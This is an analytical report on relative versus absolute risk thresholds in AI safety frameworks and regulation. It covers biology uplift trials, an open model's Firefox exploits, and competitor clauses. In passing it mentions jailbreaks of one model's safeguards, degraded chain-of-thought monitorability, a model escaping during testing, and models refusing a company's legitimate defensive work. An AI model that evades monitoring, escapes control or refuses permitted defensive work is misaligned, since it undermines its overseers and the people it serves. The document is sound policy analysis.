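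Four weeks is a short delay for a level called "Critical". OpenAI says stronger safeguards made the release acceptable, so the decision depends on how well those safeguards work, and the evidence is mixed. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. OpenAI's internal monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. According to InfoQ, OpenAI's own documentation reported a substantial decline in how well Astra's chain of thought supported this monitoring.

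Safeguards that are too strict can also block defensive work. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack on its systems, but the models refused, so the company used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating in 25 days, whereas Anthropic released Opus 4 without settling whether it had crossed the threshold. This is probably because OpenAI was testing cyber capabilities and Anthropic was testing biological ones. A cyber test can come very close to the harm, since finding an unknown flaw in a real browser is the dangerous act itself, just without a victim, but biologists have no comparable test.

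### Trials with novices

The nearest substitute in biology is a trial in which novices attempt harmless but relevant laboratory work, some with AI models and some without. By early 2025, exam-style tests had made it urgent to find out whether a beginner could turn a model's answers into working experiments. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

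Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and had nobody to guide them. The models included Opus 4 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

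Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

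The implications of this result depend on where a rule puts the burden of proof. Suppose a rule requires safeguards on any model that doubles novices' success. If safeguards are required only once a doubling is proven, the developer can point to the lack of a significant difference and do nothing. If the developer must instead rule out a doubling, it has to add the safeguards, because the interval extends to 2.62.

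The trial was too small for its result to justify doing nothing. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as they recruited, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% in the share who finish.

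The results were also old when they came out. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, when Opus 4 was almost nine months old and o3 was ten. Most general estimates put open models four to eight months behind the frontier. If the same lag holds in biology, open models had roughly caught up with the tested models by then. In that case, an open-weight developer who waited for this evidence would have received it at about the time the capability became public anyway.

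A later reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND weakens the case that hands-on skill was the real obstacle, which is how many readers interpreted the result. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined a step that participants could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces of DNA to assemble. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method. On that count, up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded at the bench.

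Much of the bad advice came from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026. A repeat of the trial might still not find a large effect, since people who chose the wrong pieces might also have failed at the lab work.

Novices gain much more from AI on work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group across eight sets of tasks. The same review describes an OpenAI study of 100 people that tested the much older GPT-4 and found at most a mild,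 statistically insignificant benefit.

Researchers disagree about how much the difficulty of laboratory work still protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The low completion rates that Hong and colleagues found are evidence against this argument, at least for unsupervised beginners with eight weeks. But Hong and colleagues also suggest that trained users can judge a model's answers and ask better questions, so a trial restricted to novices may miss the group that gains most.

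A trial can also test a relative threshold. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a hypothetical project with either the company's new Beam model or the open-weight Kimi K3. Reviewers scored the plans on 14 points. The plans made with Beam scored lower, which Reflection treated as evidence about the marginal risk of releasing it. Because the trial involved no laboratory work, Reflection could run it before launch and avoid the delay that made the larger study out of date. But the comparison cannot show whether Kimi K3 was already too helpful, and Beam would have passed even if it was.

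### Six Firefox releases

In cybersecurity, researchers have shown that a model well behind the frontier can still do harm. The makers of an open-source browser often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the update reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and exploit it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do this without human help.

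It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, each time building a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Firefox has around 200 million users.

The $1,000 may not be the full price of an attack. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

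Even with those reservations, the study poses a problem for relative thresholds. By October, GLM-5.3's lag on Epoch AI's cyber index was long enough to satisfy a six-month rule. During that lag, defenders had not closed the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it to users. Anthropic had already shown that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and Axios reported the finding in June. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build an exploit.

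An absolute threshold could have missed the danger too. OpenAI's Critical level requires exploits in *many* hardened systems, and a model that could exploit Firefox but not Chrome would probably fall short of it. GLM-5.3 would have crossed a lower threshold, set at the ability to turn published fixes into working attacks. But someone would have had to anticipate that harm and pay for the test. Epoch AI published its results about two months after Z.ai released the model.

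A rule requiring safeguards also would not have helped much once the weights were public. Ament and colleagues presented their work as a security exercise and got no refusals from any provider. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

### Saturated tests and moving definitions

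Tests become less useful as models improve. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three kinds of computer-based biology task, and every agent tested beat the median expert on all three. In one follow-up experiment, an older OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA correctly. Once every new model beats the experts, the test can no longer show that any of them is below the danger threshold, and developers have to rely on slower trials or on judgment.

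Developers can also write harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical capabilities in biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which the model predicts the results of 21 experiments that academics have not yet shared publicly, so it cannot have memorised the answers. Another recent benchmark, from OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, uses raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, because images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary work. Harder tests postpone saturation, but someone must decide which score on each new test indicates a dangerous capability.

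Companies can also move the thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a risk category, and its 2025 revision dropped it. There can be good reasons for such changes, as there were for raising the old supercomputer limits, but a company that writes its own thresholds will be most tempted to revise them when one of its products is about to cross them. Outsiders can at least compare the two published versions, whereas a relative threshold can loosen without anyone announcing a change of policy.

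Relative thresholds also have these measurement problems. To show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, a developer has to run the same imperfect proxy tests on both and elicit the full abilities of both. If the errors in the two scores are independent and typically the same size, the typical error in the difference between the scores is about 1.4 times as large. One advantage of a relative threshold is that nobody has to decide what score counts as dangerous, but this helps only if the existing level of danger is acceptable.

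Noisy tests also tend to make a relative rule more lenient and an absolute rule stricter. If a relative rule blocks only models shown to be more dangerous than the baseline, a noisy test lets through more models that exceed it. An absolute rule that requires safeguards whenever danger can't be ruled out will apply them to more models when the test is noisy, including some that don't need them. Regulators could write a cautious relative rule, but Anthropic and OpenAI have already applied the cautious absolute one, which required some extra filters for Opus 4 and a few extra weeks for Astra.

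The same caution is far more restrictive for open weights. A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability cannot add lasting safeguards to weights it publishes, so it must either keep them private or publish them and accept the risk. As tests saturate, developers will face this choice with more open models, including some that are harmless.

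## Relative clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI judged Opus 4 and Astra against absolute thresholds, but under both companies' frameworks a rival's conduct could also change the safeguards required. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation, found references to rivals' conduct in six companies' frameworks. Some were exceptions that a company could use after a model had crossed a threshold, and others were part of the threshold itself.

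### Exceptions and baselines

| Company and date of wording | What the company compares | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | A rival has passed a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires in that area |
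| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security have similar capabilities | Protection of the weights against theft |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a catastrophe would happen without "this particular model" | Whether the model counts as critical |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tools and information now available, including open-weight models | The model's assessed level of capability |
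| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model crosses the threshold |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

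Anthropic's 2025 clause was looser because a forecast that a rival would "imminently pass" a threshold was enough to trigger it. The company reasoned that the "incremental increase in risk" from its own model would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate.

Google DeepMind's clause is narrower because it mainly concerns the security of the weights, although the company also says that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. In February 2025 the company went further, saying that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it deleted that sentence in September.

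Unlike OpenAI, Meta counts a model as critical only if it is essential to an attack. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day. An attacker could use either, so neither is essential and neither is critical. Under OpenAI's framework both would be High, and OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards until it had met all its conditions for lowering them. Meta would have no exception to announce, because its model never crossed the threshold. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice.

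Microsoft's baseline rises whenever somebody publishes a better open-weight model. A new model that is six months ahead of open-weight models may add a great deal to what attackers can do at first, but may add nothing a year later. Amazon's baseline may rise too, since it is unclear whether "existing tools" includes other companies' models.

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon may have revised these texts since. Anthropic replaced its relative clause in 2026, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework that contains its relative clause.

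### Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Even then, it would consult governments first. By October 2024, the policy no longer required an emergency. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) reorganised the whole policy around what competitors do.

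Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains the change. The old policy committed the company to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The new one distinguishes between measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

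Anthropic's separation of its own commitments from its industry-wide recommendations makes little difference for some dangers. Where a model could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, and it expects to meet its industry-wide recommendation too. The separation matters more for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is a list of projects, such as ambitious security research, full logging of its internal AI development and an outside review. Anthropic could comply with its policy by completing every project and still fall short of what it thinks safety requires.

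An appendix adds commitments that depend on competitors. All but the one on better safeguards concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
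| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead, and its safety is weak or unknown | No commitment to delay |

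Anthropic's commitments therefore bind it least when a close competitor is careless. In April it added that it might pause even where none of these commitments applied, and in the current text it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. A relative rule can also tighten standards, as with the commitments to match better safeguards and with GAMAB in European transport.

The new policy also sets out how Anthropic may use marginal risk to justify a decision. If Anthropic finds that AI poses a high absolute risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how that comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to promote regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight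 body, must approve the Risk Report that contains it. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve a Risk Report by themselves.

The commitments on highly capable models may already apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, based on "what we expect from future models". The day before, in a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Even if a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic would struggle to show that it has a clear lead, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Opus 5.5 on Epoch AI's general index in October. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about all its competitors' safeguards for the second commitment to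 apply. So the policy may well not require any delay when Anthropic considers the danger greatest.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's competitor clause comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its rules for accepting risk do not mention competitors. If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the newer document did not cancel the competitor clause.

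The May document also sets a fixed baseline for biological and chemical risk by comparing how much a model helps novices with how much the tools available in 2021 did. A dangerous model released by a rival in 2026 therefore cannot make OpenAI's next model look harmless. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons similarly gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline. With a fixed baseline, a company can consider competitors when choosing safeguards without hiding how dangerous its own model is. Meta's definition does not separate the question of how dangerous a model is from the question of how competitors should affect its safeguards.

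In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), most of the framework's text dated from 2023 and no longer suited the models OpenAI was building. The stated reasons for the rewrite were Astra's abilities and another model's escape during testing, and did not include competitors. OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to rate Astra on 1 September and does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. The rewrite could keep, tighten or drop the competitor clause.

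### Three steps, tried on GLM-5.3

Williams and colleagues argue that to use a competitor clause soundly, a company must establish that the rival's model has passed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 would be a favourable case for such a clause if OpenAI wanted to relax the cyber safeguards on one of its own models, because GLM-5.3 is good at hacking and anyone can test it.

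GLM-5.3 has probably passed OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capabilities but not its Critical one. The middle tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which corresponds to High, includes models that automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox fit that description, but its failures against Chrome suggest that it is below the top tier, which corresponds to Critical. OpenAI could therefore make a case for relaxing safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High, but not on Astra.

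Even this answer depends on a slow and costly study by outside researchers. A competitor's closed model would be harder to assess, because OpenAI cannot train away its refusals, as it had to do to find out what gpt-oss could do. OpenAI could rely on the competitor's published claims, but those may be exaggerated or based on different tests. The companies could also evaluate each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

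Fasano and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. But they work for Anthropic, and a company that could save money by finding a rival's safeguards inadequate should not be the only judge of them. Much of a closed model's protection is invisible from outside. A tester who sends requests to a model may never learn what its developer removed from the training data, and two companies can reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work.

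The last step is the hardest. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which total risk would stay the same.

Attackers can use the rival's dangerous model only if they know about it. Professional criminals probably follow research on GLM-5.3, but an angry teenager may know only ChatGPT.

They must also be able to switch cheaply. To repeat the Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3, someone would need access to the model on powerful servers, suitable tools and about $1,000 for each exploit, whereas a person who already has a ChatGPT account can simply type a request. Williams and colleagues think switching is usually cheap but note that moving from a closed model to an open one can be relatively costly.

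Finally, attackers must gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider this condition the least likely to hold, citing Jones and colleagues' *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). An attacker could ask a closed OpenAI model for help with a part of an attack that GLM-5.3 cannot do, and use GLM-5.3 for whatever the OpenAI model still refuses. Relaxing the OpenAI model's safeguards would then enable attacks that GLM-5.3 could not have supported alone.

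The first two conditions matter a great deal even if the third holds. Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack, and two equally capable models could provide it. One has no safeguards, and the other's safeguards stop nine people out of ten. If 400 people know about the unprotected model and can use it, all 400 get help. Of the 600 who use the protected model, 60 get help, which brings the total to 460. If the company behind the protected model removes its safeguards, the total rises to 1,000.

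Now suppose 950 people would use the unprotected model anyway. Removing the second company's safeguards then raises the total from 955 to 1,000, an increase of under 5%. In general, if a share *s* of attackers would switch and the safeguards stop a share *b* of the rest, removing the safeguards helps an additional *b*(1 − *s*) of all attackers. The companies' argument works when *s* is close to one. It may be for the sophisticated groups in Commey's study, which have several other ways to get a capability, but this is much less likely for opportunists.

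OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival only partly solves this. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards so that they stopped half of the people who tried, they would still be far better than no safeguards, but in the first case 700 people would get help instead of 460. OpenAI would then have to decide whether 240 more potential attackers is a "meaningful" increase, a term its clause does not quantify.

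### Theft, accidents and loss of control

The relative argument is strongest for theft, the main subject of Google DeepMind's clause. A thief gains little from stealing a model if an equivalent one is free to download. The EU's code of practice appears to accept such comparisons with open models for security measures. But the argument holds only if the models are equivalent in every dangerous skill. Kimi K3, for example, was three months behind in general but much further behind at writing exploits.

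Accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, are different because the harm grows with the number of users. This is a good objection to relative reasoning in general but a weaker one to the clauses as written. OpenAI's clause covers only the severe risks that its framework tracks, so it does not let the company drop protections for vulnerable users. Anthropic's policy is likewise limited to catastrophic risks.

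Both companies' frameworks cover AI systems that might escape human control. The argument from equivalent models mostly fails for these systems, because each additional model adds nearly all of its own risk. It could even add more than its own risk, since Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might exchange code and strategies or unintentionally amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

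Courts may not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues compare AI companies with five asbestos mines that employ the same worker in turn. If exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer, each owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable for failing to provide protection. An AI company that had installed a safeguard and then removed it would be in an especially awkward position, because it could hardly claim not to have foreseen the harm.

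### How standards could fall

In a race to the bottom, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. Suppose five companies have safeguards that stop 90% of misuse, and a sixth releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 20%. Customers who dislike refusals and delays start switching to it. A clause like OpenAI's would require each of the five to stay more protective than the sixth, but each could argue for lowering its own protection to just over 20%. If a seventh company then releases a similar model with no safeguards, they could drop again.

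Competition could also raise safety standards. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and Anthropic's commitment to match better safeguards would spread improvements if other companies adopted it too. But that commitment covers only measures of comparable cost and does not necessarily require a delay.

Standards can also fall slowly, without any company defecting. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Suppose an open-weight developer publishes a model slightly better at hacking than any other downloadable model, because it thinks the benefits outweigh the small added risk. Under the wording of Microsoft's 2025 framework, that model is now part of the baseline, so a Microsoft model with the same skill adds nothing to it. Google DeepMind can consider weaker security for a model at that level. The open-weight developer's next release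 will again be only slightly better than what the public already has. Every company has followed its own framework, and none has had to announce a lower standard.

OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment would make creep easier to notice. Anthropic's policy goes further in one respect by requiring the company to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if its own share of the total is small. If every developer disclosed this, regulators could see the total rising, though they would still need the power to act on it.

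*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also warns that measuring risk against competitors could let companies weaken their standards collectively. It found that most providers used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision. When a relative clause is vague and the decision-maker is unnamed, a company can easily invoke the clause without outsiders being able to challenge it easily.

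### The companies' reply

The companies' main reply is that strong safeguards on one model achieve little when an equally capable model has none. Williams and colleagues point out that biosecurity experts may similarly regard the added risk from one more laboratory studying a virus as fairly low when several already do, although regulators supervise those laboratories far more strictly than anyone supervises AI developers. The companies' argument is strong when the other model is GLM-5.3 and the users are professional hackers. It is much weaker when the other model is closed and outsiders cannot inspect its safeguards, or when the harm is accidental.

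Anthropic now relies more on the argument, made in its policy, that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with "the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

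This argument depends on whether a pause would hand the lead to a more careless developer and whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other developers safer, not on what attackers know or how easily they switch. Both claims are plausible but very hard to test. The argument also has no natural stopping point, because the more dangerous AI becomes, the more it matters who leads and the stronger the reason to continue. Under Anthropic's approval procedure, its board and trust would have to decide when to stop, but the policy does not specify what level of risk would be too much.

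In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI is more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about competitive constraints to commitments that a company would break in practice, and it values the new reports. But it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the reports.

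### Whether any company has used a clause

No company is publicly known to have invoked one of these clauses to lower its safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such decision, and none has come to light. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic also may not have needed a marginal-risk argument that summer, because the absolute risk from its models appeared to be low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, although it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

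OpenAI came close to this kind of reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models before releasing it. But OpenAI had also concluded that gpt-oss was below its High capability threshold, so it did not need an exception.

In the best-known decisions since then, companies have instead become more cautious. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards even though capable open-weight models with weak safeguards were already public. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

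So far, the exceptions at Anthropic and OpenAI have probably mattered less than their critics feared. Much less is known about companies that build a comparison with rivals' models into the threshold itself. Under its 2025 framework, Meta could have decided that one of its models was not critical because a rival's model could do the same harm, without having to lower a safeguard or announce an exception.

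## Relative and absolute thresholds in law and government review

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, but a legal threshold binds every developer it covers until a legislature or regulator changes it. Legal texts also mix relative and absolute thresholds. Most base their thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer can estimate that number before training starts, when there is no model to test.

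| Rule | Models covered | Does coverage depend on other models? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Yes in the definition, no in the presumption |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025, never enforced) | Closed models above 10²⁶ operations, unless weaker than the best open-weight model | Yes |
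| US review framework (August 2026, as reported) | Closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk | Yes |

These rules rarely ban the models they cover. The EU Act requires developers of covered models to assess and reduce severe risks. The two state laws mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the US framework is nominally voluntary. Only the Diffusion Rule would have required developers to get a licence, and only for sending weights abroad.

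### A relative definition with a fixed shortcut

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities, so that regulators don't have to rank every model. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can extend the duties to models below the threshold or change the threshold.

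When EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the comparison and the figure covered much the same models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found only four models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of that year, the largest of them Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10²⁵. By April 2025 there were about 30. A new model just above the line is now probably well behind the best, so its developer can plausibly argue for an exemption from the extra duties, even if the model can do everything that worried legislators in 2023.

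The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance with the Act, contains two further comparisons. Under one, a developer need not arrange independent outside testing for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to raise the risk. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risk unacceptable. Most of the company clauses lack that last condition, so a careless rival's model can serve as the baseline.

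The Code also exempts a developer from the commitment to secure a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is the same as Google DeepMind's and has the same weakness, because the closed model can be worse in general but better at something dangerous.

California and New York chose a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law also includes one relative test, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or website as evidence that information was already available, but not a rival's chatbot. New AI releases therefore don't raise this baseline,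 though they can raise Microsoft's.

### Fixed and frontier-linked compute figures

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models such thresholds will cover, using Epoch AI's database of notable models. They projected the world's supply of AI computing power, assumed developers would use 30–40% of it to train models for release, and divided that compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and the largest model's share.

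They also tried a frontier-linked threshold. A regulator might note the size of the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model at least a tenth that size. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals for 2028.

| Year | All models so far above 10²⁵ | All models so far above 10²⁶ | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
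| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The counts for the EU and American thresholds are cumulative, while the count for the frontier-linked threshold restarts each year, so it is fairer to compare how many models each adds annually. In 2028, the EU threshold would cover about 48 new models, the American threshold about 34, and the frontier-linked threshold about 15.

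These forecasts are rough. The database misses many lesser-known models, so the counts for the lower threshold are probably too low. The counts also include models offered only in places such as China, where neither EU nor US rules apply. Kumar and Manning's intervals contained the true counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they fitted the forecast to data from those years. The general pattern is more reliable than any of the numbers because it follows from the growth of training runs.

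A steady caseload is convenient for a regulator with a fixed staff but has little to do with danger. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the better design depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute size or from its position relative to the frontier. Training compute for leading models has grown four to five times a year. At 4.5 times, a training run that sets the record today falls outside the factor-of-ten band after about 18 months (log 10 ÷ log 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years). The frontier-linked threshold therefore works as a time delay, after which anyone could train a model as large as today's record-holder without being covered. Better algorithms would probably make that model more capable.

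Better algorithms also undermine fixed figures. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 with less than 1% of the computation, by Epoch AI's estimates. That was under half the EU's figure, and V3.2 would also have escaped a relative threshold covering models within a factor of ten of the frontier's computation. A fixed figure can therefore cover too many harmless models and still miss dangerous ones.

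De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that developers can plan a training run to stay just under a compute limit, and that post-training that uses little compute can change what a model does without crossing it. De Mooy would use compute only to select models for closer review. Regulators would then test those models for dangerous capabilities and consider how the developer plans to release them. This seems the best use of a compute threshold, though it relies on the same imperfect tests that companies use, and models below the threshold would not be tested.

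### The Diffusion Rule's open-weight floor

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly controlled chips, but it also added the first American control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (dual-use models have both civilian and military uses). Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the control did not apply to open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

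The rule combined an absolute threshold with a relative one. It controlled a closed model's weights only if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations and the model was at least as powerful as the best open-weight model. In April 2025, only two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The open-weight floor, like the lower bound in the 1995 supercomputer study, tracks what buyers can get anyway. It also limits how long the control lasts. If open models trail the frontier by four to eight months, each closed model's weights stay controlled for roughly that long after release, and then a foreign developer can end the control by publishing a better model.

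An exporter and a regulator could easily disagree about when that had happened, as the spread of estimates for GLM-5.2's lag suggests. Kimi K3 was weak at writing exploits for its general level, so under a ranking by general power, its release could have freed closed models from controls even though they were better at exploits than anything available for download.

The floor was never tested in practice because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, just before the restrictions were due to take effect, that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. BIS had still not formally repealed the rule by January 2026 (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*). In June 2026 the control on weights was still in the regulations but was not being enforced, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions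 Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

### The June 2026 order

The administration returned to the subject after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

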